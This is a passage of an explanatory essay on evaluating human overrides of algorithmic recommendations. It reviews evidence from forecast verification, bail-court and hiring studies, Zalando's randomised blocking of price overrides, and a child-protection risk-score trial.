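(forecast probability − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose the guidance gives a 30% chance of rain and the forecaster changes it to 60%. If it rains, the guidance scores 0.49 and the forecaster 0.16. If it stays dry, the guidance scores 0.09 and the forecaster 0.36. One day proves little, but over many such days the change improves the average score only if it rains on more than 45% of them, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

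Baars and Mass (2005), in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus, and Weighted Model Output Statistics*, compared official US forecasts with guidance at 29 places over a year. On most measures, a simple average of three sets of guidance matched or beat the human forecasters. The forecasters did best relative to the guidance on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal for the season, which is when one would expect a person to add the most.

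The US National Hurricane Center publishes verification reports on its own forecasts. It measures track error as the distance between a storm centre's predicted and actual positions, with the actual positions worked out afterwards by analysts from all the available data. It scores the models on the same storms and times. It also uses a simple baseline forecast, calculated only from a storm's recent movement and how past storms behaved, which plays the same role as last month's sales in forecast value added.

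A fair comparison must use only the guidance that forecasters had when they wrote the forecast. Some models finish running after the deadline, so the center compares its forecasts with an adjusted version of each such model's previous run. Otherwise, these models would have the advantage of newer observations.

AI models have now overtaken the official forecasts on this measure, at least for part of one season. Michael Lowry (September 2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through September 6 of the 2026 season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' tracks better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equal on storm strength.

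A gap of that size is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't measure overrides, because the center's forecasters don't start from DeepMind's track and then decide whether to change it. They weigh many models and have to judge in advance which to trust, while someone comparing the models in September can pick the one that did best. There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be, because successive forecasts of one storm tend to share the same error. Besides aiming for accuracy, the forecasters try not to move a predicted track back and forth with every new model run, since people deciding whether to evacuate need stable advice. This can make an official forecast slower to follow a model that turns out to be right.

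To audit overrides, the center could choose one model or an average of models before the season and treat its forecast track as the recommendation. It would then look only at forecasts that departed from that track by more than a set distance, and measure how often the forecaster's track was closer to the storm's actual track and by how much.

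## Court and hiring records in which some outcomes are never seen

Bail courts and employers can't check every decision against its outcome, as weather services can, because they only see how people behave after being released or hired. This problem is called selective labels. Economists partly get around it by comparing decision-makers. If two judges receive similar defendants and one releases more of them, the behavior of the additional defendants she releases gives some idea of how the people jailed by the stricter judge would have behaved if released.

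### Making a lenient judge stricter

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to compare bail judges in New York City with a machine-learning model. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes the judges' task as predicting whether a defendant would fail to appear in court if released. Kleinberg and colleagues built their model from past cases, so the judges never saw its predictions and could not have overridden them.

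The comparison relies on a method called *contraction*, which *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced. It has four steps:

1. Find a lenient judge and a strict judge who receive similar defendants, for instance because the court assigns cases by rota.
2. Take only the defendants whom the lenient judge released. The court knows how all of them behaved.
3. Have the algorithm rank these defendants by risk and "jail" the riskiest until the share still free matches the strict judge's release rate.
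4. Compare the misconduct rate among those still free with the rate among the people the strict judge released.

Here is an invented example in which each judge has 100 defendants:

| | Released | Missed court | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Strict judge | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Lenient judge's releases, after the algorithm jails 30 more | 60 | 6 | 10% |

The strict judge and the algorithm both end up with 60 people free, but fewer of the algorithm's 60 miss court, so the algorithm made better choices about whom to jail. The lenient judge had actually released all of the algorithm's 60, so nobody had to guess how they would behave.

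Contraction can only shrink the released group. The algorithm can't release any of the ten people the lenient judge jailed, so the method can't assess her own decisions. She may also have jailed those ten because of private information, in which case the algorithm benefits from her knowledge. The last row of the table therefore shows how the algorithm does with some help from a lenient judge.

In a policy simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm could cut crime (here, mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The algorithm would free some people whom the judges jailed, so the researchers could not rely on contraction alone and had to estimate how those people would have behaved.

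Few courts use advanced machine-learning models. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one such system in real use for criminal risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most courts that use an algorithm have a simple points system, and researchers had the chance to study overrides of one such system directly.

### Bail judges who could overrule an algorithm

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm gave each defendant points for facts such as age at first arrest and pending charges, then grouped the totals into six levels of risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only at the highest level. Unlike the judge in the Dane County trial, these judges saw the recommendation in every case, and they could override it for any reason.

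| Recommendation | Cases | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 31,992 | 3,784 (harsh) | 12% |
| Detain | 5,863 | 3,142 (lenient) | 54% |
| All | 37,855 | 6,926 | 18% |

The judges were much more likely to override a recommendation to detain than one to release, but most of their overrides were still harsher than the algorithm's recommendation, because it recommended release so often.

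The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. It included information the algorithm did not have, such as a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and any aggravating factors noted by a pretrial officer. The defendant then appeared by video from jail for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. The judges therefore knew far less about defendants than physicians know about patients they have examined.

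Money bail makes it harder to tell whether a judge meant to override the algorithm. The study counts anyone who went free before trial as released, including people who paid bail, and counts anyone who couldn't pay as detained. In 82% of the lenient overrides, the defendant went free on money bail. In some of these cases, the judge may have set a high amount expecting the defendant to stay in jail, and the family may then have found the money.

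### Estimating what the algorithm would have achieved

For each judge, Angelova and colleagues calculate ΔM, the defendants' misconduct rate under the judge's decisions minus the rate under the algorithm's, at the same release rate. The judge's rate comes from court records. The algorithm's rate is harder to find because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed, and the records don't show what those people would have done if released.

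Suppose a judge releases 80% of her defendants. At that release rate, the algorithm would release the 80% with the lowest scores, so the number needed is

M(algorithm) = misconduct rate if everyone with a score at or below the cut-off went free

Evaluating the algorithm only on the people in this low-scoring group whom judges released can make it look better than it is. If the judges jailed the riskiest members of the group, those they released will be safer than the group as a whole.

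Angelova and colleagues instead rely on the court assigning judges to shifts almost at random, so that judges working at similar times see similar defendants. Their method builds on *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022). For the low-scoring group, they plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then fit a straight line through these points and read off the predicted misconduct rate at a release rate of 100%.

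Suppose one judge releases 80% of the group and 12% of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90% and 13% of those released commit misconduct. A line through these two points rises by one percentage point for every ten points of release, giving an estimated misconduct rate of 14% if everyone were released. If a judge actually released everyone in the group, that rate could be measured directly, without the line.

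Repeating this at nine cut-offs gave the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate across the judges' range of release rates. Some of the results were:

| Share of defendants released | Algorithm's misconduct rate |
|---|---|
| 69.4% | 11.5% |
| 79.9% | 13.0% |
| 84.5% | 13.8% |
| 92.1% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 14.7% |

A judge who released 79.9% of defendants and had a misconduct rate of 16% would have a ΔM of three points. The table also shows that the algorithm was only a modest predictor, which made it easier for judges to outperform. Jailing the 30% of defendants it rated riskiest would have lowered the misconduct rate by just over three points.

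### How the judges did

On average, the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm's at the same release rate, with a standard error of 0.5. (The standard error measures the uncertainty due to chance, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.) An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 points), and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random (standard error 14.1 points). The 2025 version of the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same 90% and 10%.

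The 90% is the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm, not a share of overrides. Of the defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice, 71% had no recorded misconduct. A court that counts misconduct as three times as bad as a needless detention would need 75% to break even, so these lenient overrides fell short by that standard. There is no comparable figure for the harsh overrides.

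The 90% is an estimate corrected for chance, not a count of particular judges. Before the correction, 76% of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm. Luck makes judges look more different from one another than they are, so the correction in effect pulls each estimate towards the average of +2.4 points, and some judges who had seemed better than the algorithm no longer do. The correction assumes that the judges' true results follow a bell curve, but another method without this assumption gave a similar figure, 92%. The remaining 10% is about six of the 62 judges, but the individual estimates are too noisy to identify them reliably.

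Angelova and colleagues also tested a more advanced machine-learning model that used the same facts as the points system. It lowered the misconduct rate by a further 0.4 percentage points on average, and an estimated 95% of judges did worse than the model.

They estimate that following the points system at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year. They also observe that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate from 15.9% to 14.7%. On these figures, though, the number of defendants who commit misconduct would rise from about 5,000 of the 31,350 actually released to about 5,600 of all 37,855.

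### What set the better judges apart

To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups. They labeled 43 low-skill because each had at least a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm, and labeled the other 19 high-skill. A judge with few cases could be labeled high-skill only because there was too little evidence that she was worse than the algorithm, and the high-skill judges did have fewer cases, about 420 each compared with 700. The average ΔM was −1.5 points in the high-skill group and +3.5 in the low-skill group, but sorting judges by their results exaggerates the difference because some of those results were due to luck.

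Luck did not explain all the differences between judges. For the 54 judges with enough cases, the researchers compared results in the first and second halves of each judge's caseload. Each additional point in a judge's predicted misconduct rate relative to the algorithm in the first half was associated with an additional 0.69 points in the second (standard error 0.27). After allowing for noise, the correlation between the two halves was 0.64. A court could therefore learn something about a judge from her record, but not enough to be confident about each judge.

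The high-skill judges did not override the algorithm significantly more or less often than the others. They also gave similar weight to the facts used in the score. Angelova and colleagues checked this by building one model to imitate the high-skill judges' decisions from the recorded facts and another to imitate the low-skill judges'. The two models did about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. But the high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.7 percentage points lower than their model's, while the low-skill judges' rate was 2.8 points higher than their model's.

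In Dawes's terms, the low-skill judges would have done better by following their own usual policy, while the high-skill judges seem to have known about some real "broken legs", meaning unusual facts about a case that justify overriding the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the groups differ mainly in how they use private information.

Some differences in the written reports fit this explanation. Low-skill judges were 9.1 points less likely to release defendants with an out-of-state address than other defendants with the same score and similar records. For high-skill judges, the gap was 3.3 points. The researchers say such an address did not predict misconduct particularly well. Low-skill judges were also more lenient than high-skill judges towards defendants with aggravating factors or a violent charge involving an adult, which did predict misconduct.

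The better judges may also have prevented misconduct rather than predicted it. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. If these measures worked, a judge who used them well would have a low misconduct rate even if she was no better at telling who was dangerous. Low-skill judges were 9.9 points more likely to set money bail, and they did particularly badly when they used it. To set bail, a judge must guess what a defendant can afford, which the report did not cover, so bad guesses may explain part of their poor results.

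Vivid events seem to have affected the low-skill judges more. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a murder or other serious violent crime while on pretrial release, judges released 5.4 percentage points fewer defendants over the next four shifts (standard error 1.7). Their release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift. A different judge had usually released the person arrested, so the case provided little information about the next defendants. The drop was 10.0 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 for white defendants.

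The drop in release rates came from low-skill judges. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that their rate had fallen about 12 percentage points by the second shift, while the high-skill judges' rate barely changed. The difference between the groups over all four shifts just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, so the evidence for it is suggestive but not firm.

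Experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not reliably predict which judges were good at this. Former police officers did worse, with a ΔM about 2.5 points higher than other judges' (standard error 0.7). Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, high-skill judges were less likely to say they gave weight to race and more likely to mention mental health, drug use and money.

### Whether the judges wanted something else

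ΔM counts a missed court date and a violent crime equally. A judge who tolerated missed dates in order to prevent violence would look like a bad predictor when she was actually pursuing a different aim. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with other outcomes:

| Outcome | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Any misconduct | 90% | 69% |
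| Missed court date | 76% | 20% |
| New arrest | 89% | 84% |
| New arrest for a violent crime | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |

The judges were worst at predicting violence and best at predicting missed court dates. If they had been concentrating on violence, they should have predicted it relatively well, so a focus on violence doesn't excuse most of them.

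Racial fairness doesn't explain the results either. Among defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, the gap between white and non-white release rates was larger for about two thirds of the judges than for the algorithm. The more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps, so there is little sign that the less accurate judges were giving up accuracy for fairness.

The researchers also repeated the comparison within categories of race, age, education and seriousness of charge, to check whether judges favoured some groups of defendants. In every category, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. These checks can't rule out every motive. A judge who frees a risky defendant because he looks after his sick mother may have judged the risk correctly. City law doesn't allow her to release him for that reason, so she has still failed at her legal task, but teaching her to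 predict better would not change her decision.

### How much rests on the fitted line

Without the comparison between judges, the court's records would show only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The share would be 98% if none of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, and 0% if all of them would have. The 90% finding therefore depends on the assumptions that judges receive similar defendants and that the fitted line is accurate at 100%.

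The assumption that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants looks reasonable. Judges work in rotation at a court that never closes, and on comparable shifts both groups had defendants with much the same records.

The fitted line also seems sound for the comparison with the algorithm. Among defendants with low scores, at least one judge usually released everyone, so the line barely extends beyond the data. As a stricter test, Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and assumed the worst case for the algorithm among the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm (standard error 7.7).

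The comparison with random release is much shakier. It needs an estimate for all defendants, including the high-risk ones whom judges often jail, so the line has to go further beyond the data. Small changes in method make a large difference here:

| Method | Worse than the algorithm | Worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| No adjustment for when judges worked | 97% | 41% |
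| Line allowed to bend | 98% | 92% |

Another reason to doubt the estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if all had been released is that it implies a rate of only about 9% among those jailed, given the 15.9% rate among those released. Yet the algorithm had recommended detaining four in ten of the jailed defendants, and when judges released people it had recommended detaining, 29% committed misconduct. For the estimate to be right, judges would have needed remarkably bad judgment, consistently jailing the lowest-risk defendants among those the algorithm recommended detaining.

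The line may be too low. Jailed defendants are about a sixth of the total, so a one-point error in the overall rate produces an error of about six points in theirs. Their true rate could well be as high as that of the people released. The claim that most judges would have done better by flipping a coin is therefore much less certain than the claim that most did worse than the algorithm.

### A test that leaves the judge's aims open

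To use ΔM, a researcher must specify what judges are trying to achieve. Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) develops a test that requires less. It checks whether a judge's decisions are consistent with any view of how bad a missed court date is compared with a needless detention. If no such view fits her decisions, she must be misjudging risk.

If a judge predicts well, the people she frees should not be riskier on average than the people she jails, wherever she sets her threshold. This holds even if she has private information, which can change whom she frees and whom she jails but not which group is riskier.

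A reviewer can use other judges' decisions to set an upper limit on how many of the defendants a judge jailed would have missed court if released. Suppose a judge has 100 defendants who have never missed a court date (the figures are invented). She jails 40 and releases 60, of whom five miss court. A more lenient colleague with 100 similar defendants releases 95, of whom ten miss court. If the five the colleague jailed would all have missed court too, the total would be 15 in 100. Because the two groups are similar, at most about 15 of the first judge's defendants would have missed court if she had released them all. Five of those she released did, so at most about ten of the 40 she jailed would have, or 25%.

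Suppose the same judge also sees defendants who have missed three court dates, and 40% of those she releases miss another. She is freeing people with an average risk of 40% while jailing people whose average risk is at most 25%. No single risk threshold can produce this, so she is putting too little weight on past missed dates.

The researcher still has to make one assumption about the judge's values, which in this example is that the judge does not consider jailing someone with a clean record less harmful than jailing someone who has missed three court dates. Rambachan's method lets the threshold vary with some characteristics, such as age, as long as others affect only the judge's view of the risk. The more characteristics a researcher allows to change the threshold, the harder it is to prove that the judge made a mistake.

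Rambachan applied the test to pretrial decisions in New York City. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes his estimate that "at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes" about misconduct. This is compatible with the 90% found by Angelova and colleagues because the 20% is a minimum. A judge fails the test only if no permitted set of values can explain her decisions, so she could pass and still predict less well than an algorithm, for example because her decisions vary from day to day. The New York judges also weren't overriding the algorithms in these studies, so the 20% describes their judgment in general.

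Rambachan's approach is useful when people disagree about what a decision is for. A judge with a poor ΔM can say that she cares about something the measure leaves out, but she will find it harder to defend jailing the safer of two groups if she accepts that risk is the only relevant difference between them.

### Hiring managers who overrule a job test

An employer learns how long someone stays in a job only by hiring that person. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising). Managers could still hire anyone they wanted, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available had overridden the test.

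After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 15% longer. Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires overall than managers with similar applicants who followed it. If overrides had mostly been based on useful private information, such as a good impression at interview, the managers who made more of them should have hired better people.

This comparison uses only the average results of the people each manager hired, so it doesn't require guessing how rejected applicants would have done. But managers may differ in more than how often they override. A manager at an unpopular site might hire yellow applicants because the green ones turn her down, and her staff might leave early because of the site. Employers also want more than a long stay, so a manager may knowingly hire someone who will leave after a year if she expects him to be excellent until then. And poor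 average results among managers who override often don't show that other managers' rare overrides are bad.

For bail judges, it is less clear whether frequent overriding is a warning sign. Each extra percentage point in the override rate was associated with a ΔM 0.2 points higher, the same direction as in hiring, but the standard error was 0.12, so this could be chance. If a court singled out the judges who override most, it would probably include some good judges.

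Angelova and colleagues cite two medical findings that together give reason for similar caution. Abaluck and colleagues found no measurable justification for most departures from treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that physicians and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more about medication.

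## Randomised trials in working organisations

Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because nobody had tried both decisions on comparable people. A randomised trial tries both by choosing at random which cases get the person's decision. The two groups of cases then differ only by chance in everything else, including private information that researchers can't see.

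### What to randomise

In a *blocking trial*, people see the recommendation and propose overrides as usual, but the organisation cancels a random half of those overrides and applies the recommendation instead. Comparing the two halves shows whether overriding improved results in those cases. In a *display trial*, people see the recommendation in only a random half of cases, and comparing the two halves shows whether seeing it improves their decisions.

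The two designs can give opposite impressions of the same people. Suppose physicians get 70 of 100 cases right on their own and 76 when they see an algorithm's recommendations, 20 of which they override. The algorithm alone would get 80 right. A display trial would show that the algorithm helps physicians get six more cases right. A blocking trial would show that cancelling their overrides gets another four right, a gain of 20 percentage points in accuracy on the overridden cases. A hospital that ran only the display trial would have good reason to keep the software but wouldn't learn whether to restrict overrides.

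Randomly blocking overrides is hard to justify when mistakes can ruin lives. A trial in court would mean jailing some people whom the judge had decided to release and releasing some she had decided to jail. A shop risks only money, so the clearest trial of overrides comes from retail.

### Blocked price changes at Zalando

Zalando is an online fashion retailer with more than 50 million customers. Each week its software forecasts how many of each product it would sell in each country at each of 15 possible discounts. It then sets a discount of between 0% and 70% to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who each specialise in an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override the price, but only to lower it, and their discount applies in every country.

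*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials that blocked managers' overrides at the company, where three of the four authors worked. To limit the financial risk, the first trial covered only the half of overrides that the company expected to do worst, involving 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, the company blocked the overrides on a random selection of these products. The managers didn't know about the trial, so they couldn't respond by, for example, proposing larger discounts.

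The researchers randomised groups of similar products instead of single products. Otherwise, shoppers might have switched from a dress whose discount had been blocked to a similar one that was still discounted, and blocking would have seemed to lose more sales than it did.

The second trial lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time the company blocked all overrides in the treatment group, however good it expected them to be. The table gives the effect of blocking on the products that managers had tried to reprice:

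| Effect of blocking | First trial, worse half of overrides | Second trial, all overrides | Second trial, worse half | Second trial, better half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | −65% | −39% | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | +237% | −13% (not significant) | +11% (not significant) | −32% |

Profit can rise while revenue falls sharply if the managers' prices were barely above cost. Suppose a coat costs the company €48. At €50 it sells 100 coats, for €5,000 in revenue and €200 in profit. At €68 it sells 35, for €2,380 in revenue and €700 in profit. The percentage gain in profit is large because the original profit was so small. In the first trial, part of the sample would have lost money with the managers' discounts in place.

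The second trial does not support banning overrides. Profit fell by 13% with all overrides blocked. That fall could be chance, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 29% to a rise of about 4%, so a large gain from blocking them all is unlikely. Blocking only the better half of overrides clearly reduced profit.

The first trial's 237% rise in profit also did not recur. The worse half of overrides in the second trial should resemble those in the first, but blocking them raised profit by only 11%, which could be due to chance. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the smaller sample, but even the top of the margin of error, about 30%, is far below 237%. The managers' smaller discounts in the second trial are probably one reason, since blocking them raised prices by about 15%, compared with roughly a third in the first.

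Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Managers often cut prices to clear stock that isn't selling, and a coat left unsold in the trial may need a deeper discount at the end of the season. Unless the company's profit figure allows for this, the trials are somewhat unfair to the managers.

The managers may also have given sales volume a different priority from the one built into the software. Every override lowered a price, and the trials did not compare the managers with software that discounted as heavily. The trials therefore show how the overrides affected profit, but not whether managers are worse than the software at choosing which products to discount.

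### Predicting which overrides will fail

The company already had sales forecasts at 15 discount levels, so it could grade overrides before they took effect. For each override, it calculated the profit margin it expected at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, and ranked the overrides by the difference. The worst were those where it expected the manager's price to earn much less than the algorithm's.

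Such a forecast can favour the manager's price, even though the algorithm uses it to choose the most profitable one, because the algorithm must also obey guardrails, such as a limit on how much a price can change from one week to the next. These keep it from relying too heavily on uncertain forecasts, but managers can go beyond them. Huelden and colleagues think this explains the best overrides, in which the manager chooses a price outside the guardrails and the forecast supports it.

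On this account, a manager's knowledge makes it safe to break a rule that usually prevents mistakes. But the guardrails may also be too tight, in which case the company could loosen them and get some of the benefit without the managers. The trials can't distinguish between these explanations because they didn't test the software with looser guardrails.

The bad overrides were probably due in part to managers using one discount for every country. When the company blocked overrides, discounts varied more between countries, which is consistent with the software adapting them to local demand. Letting managers override a price in one country at a time might therefore prevent some bad overrides, but it would give them more work.

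Grading overrides this way uses only the software's data, so it can't account for a "broken leg", a decisive fact missing from that data. If a manager cuts a price because she has noticed a change in fashion that the forecast missed, her override may get a poor grade because the forecast is wrong. A company that blocks every poorly graded override will block some good ones like hers.

### Overrides of new and old car parts

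*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override a data-driven tool that helped decide which products to drop. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products in their growth stage but reduced it for mature and declining products.

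Private information could explain this pattern. A part that is new to the market has little sales history for the tool to learn from, but a merchant may know which car models use the part and when those cars are likely to need repairs. After the part has sold for years, the records contain most of what she knows about demand, and her override mainly adds her own inconsistency or attachment to a familiar product.

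The Zalando results also fit this explanation. Fashion products are replaced quickly, so the software has only short sales histories, and the managers' overrides did no clear harm on average. But the companies differ in many other ways, and merchants could do better with growing products for other reasons, such as paying more attention to them. A retailer that wanted to allow overrides only for new products could test the idea by blocking a random share of overrides at each stage of a product's life.

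### The bail trial in Dane County

The Dane County bail trial randomised whether the judge in each case saw an algorithm's recommendation. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula turns these scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without payment. The analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and compares one judge's decisions with and without the recommendation.

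The researchers can compare how often the judge demands cash bail needlessly in the two groups, even though selective labels hide which demands were needless. Suppose there are 100 defendants in each group. With the recommendation, the judge gives signature bonds to 60 people who then stay out of trouble. Without it, the number is 58. Because the defendants were assigned at random, about the same number in each group, H, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge therefore demands cash bail needlessly H − 60 times with the recommendation and H − 58 times without it, which is two fewer with the recommendation, whatever H is. Researchers can count the signature bonds that end in a new arrest directly, because these are visible in both groups.

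Seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to either kind of error. It changed which defendants received cash bail, but the share receiving it was nearly the same, at 25% without the recommendation and 26% with it.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so comparing the judge with the algorithm is harder and depends on the cases where they disagreed. According to the preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases and overrode it in 232, choosing a more lenient decision in 162 and a harsher one in 70.

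The court can see how the 162 people behaved on signature bonds. Suppose that 50 of them had a new arrest and 112 did not (the real counts may differ). The algorithm would then have demanded cash bail needlessly from 112 people, while the judge gave signature bonds to 50 people who went on to offend. Nobody knows how the other 70 would have behaved on signature bonds, but the extreme possibilities set limits:

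| Algorithm's errors minus judge's | If all 70 would have stayed out of trouble | If all 70 would have had a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Needless cash bail | +42 | +112 |
| Signature bond followed by arrest | −50 | +20 |
| All errors | −8 | +132 |

In this example, the algorithm certainly requires needless cash bail more often than the judge, and it probably makes more errors overall. The real results for new arrests were similar. The algorithm would have required needless cash bail significantly more often, but the difference in the other kind of error was unclear. For missed court dates and violent crime, its total error rate was also significantly higher.

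The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of error is considered. For new arrests, the judge's unaided decisions were clearly better than the algorithm's only if requiring cash bail needlessly is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as granting a signature bond that ends in an arrest. Many people would consider the arrest worse, and under that weighting the data don't show whether the judge or the algorithm did better. But none of the weights that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried made the algorithm clearly better.

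They also looked for a rule for when to show the judge the recommendation. The best one they found showed it only for defendants with high scores and a violence warning, and it lowered the error rate by just one percentage point. They also had an older language model, Llama 3, make the decisions using the same facts as the Public Safety Assessment, and its decisions, too, required cash bail needlessly more often than the judge's did.

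The judge in Dane County could see which cases came with a recommendation, whereas the managers in Zalando's first trial didn't know a trial was under way. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) warns that a trial's design can bias the people whose decisions it measures. The judge decided both kinds of case, and might have applied lessons from the recommendations to hearings without them. That would make the recommendations look less influential than they were.

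*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, covers cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. It confirms that the recommendations changed decisions but not what happened afterwards. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the recommendation was available and 58% when it was not. Across all cases, 28% of defendants committed a new crime when the recommendation was available and 27% when it was not, a difference that is probably due to chance.

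Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the score predicted risk only weakly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Second, bail may not have deterred people. By their estimate, the kind of bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, many of the cash bail demands counted as correct in the earlier analysis prevented nothing, because the person would have offended anyway.

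### Why both bail results can be true

In Dane County, which Ben-Michael and colleagues studied, the judge seems to have done better than the algorithm, while in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, an estimated 90% of judges did worse. These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the algorithm at its own threshold, where it recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge demanded it from only about 25%.

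An algorithm can rank people better than a judge and still make more errors if its threshold is too strict. Here is an invented example with 100 defendants, of whom 25 would have a new arrest on a signature bond:

| | Cash bail | Needless cash bail | Signature bond followed by arrest | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Algorithm at its own threshold | 35 | 21 | 11 | 32 |
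| Algorithm at the judge's rate | 25 | 14 | 14 | 28 |

The algorithm makes two more errors than the judge at its own threshold, but two fewer if it sets cash bail as rarely as she does. At its own threshold, it sets cash bail for ten more people than she does, and only three of those ten would have had a new arrest. A study like the one in Dane County would report that the algorithm makes more errors than the judge, and a study like that of Angelova and colleagues would report that it makes fewer.

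The judges may also differ, because the Dane County analysis covers only one, who could belong to the minority who outperform an algorithm. The algorithms were different too, and the one in Dane County may have been easier to outperform.

None of this shows that the Dane County judge ranked defendants less accurately than the algorithm did. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can assess any rule that uses the recorded facts. Researchers could therefore use the same data to test a version of the algorithm that requires cash bail only from the riskiest quarter of defendants, which is close to the judge's rate. If the judge still made fewer errors, a difference in threshold would no longer explain the result.

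The comparison at the algorithm's own threshold is still useful to a court deciding whether to make the existing recommendations binding, because the court needs to know how they would work as they are. If the court finds that the threshold is the problem, it can change the threshold without concluding that its judges predict better than the algorithm.

### A risk score for child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a display trial in a Colorado county where social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Teams of about five meet each weekday morning to discuss the latest reports and send an investigator in about 30% of cases.

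The algorithm gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. That risk is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The score mainly reflects the family's past contact with child protection services. It leaves out the new allegation, which the workers hear in full, so they always have information that the algorithm doesn't use.

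The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Workers could see the scores only for randomly selected households, and each household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records, which did not depend on the workers' decisions in the way that later abuse reports might.

Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but a broader index of six kinds of hospital visit also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children with extremely high harm, the top 1% of the whole sample, was 60% lower. That is the strongest result statistically, but the researchers had not registered this measure in advance, so the result calls for more caution than its p-value suggests.

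The workers achieved this without investigating more families, by choosing better among children with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate had fewer harm-related hospital visits afterwards than the equivalent group without scores, and investigators more often found injuries on the children they did visit. The workers did not simply follow the scores, since children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before.

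Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider the new allegation. Notes from the meetings fit this idea. When workers could see the score, they were more likely to mention the other children in the family, who had custody, and whether a problem was new. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes. But the notes vary in quality, and it's unclear from the trial whether the number itself helped or just reminded workers to think about family history.

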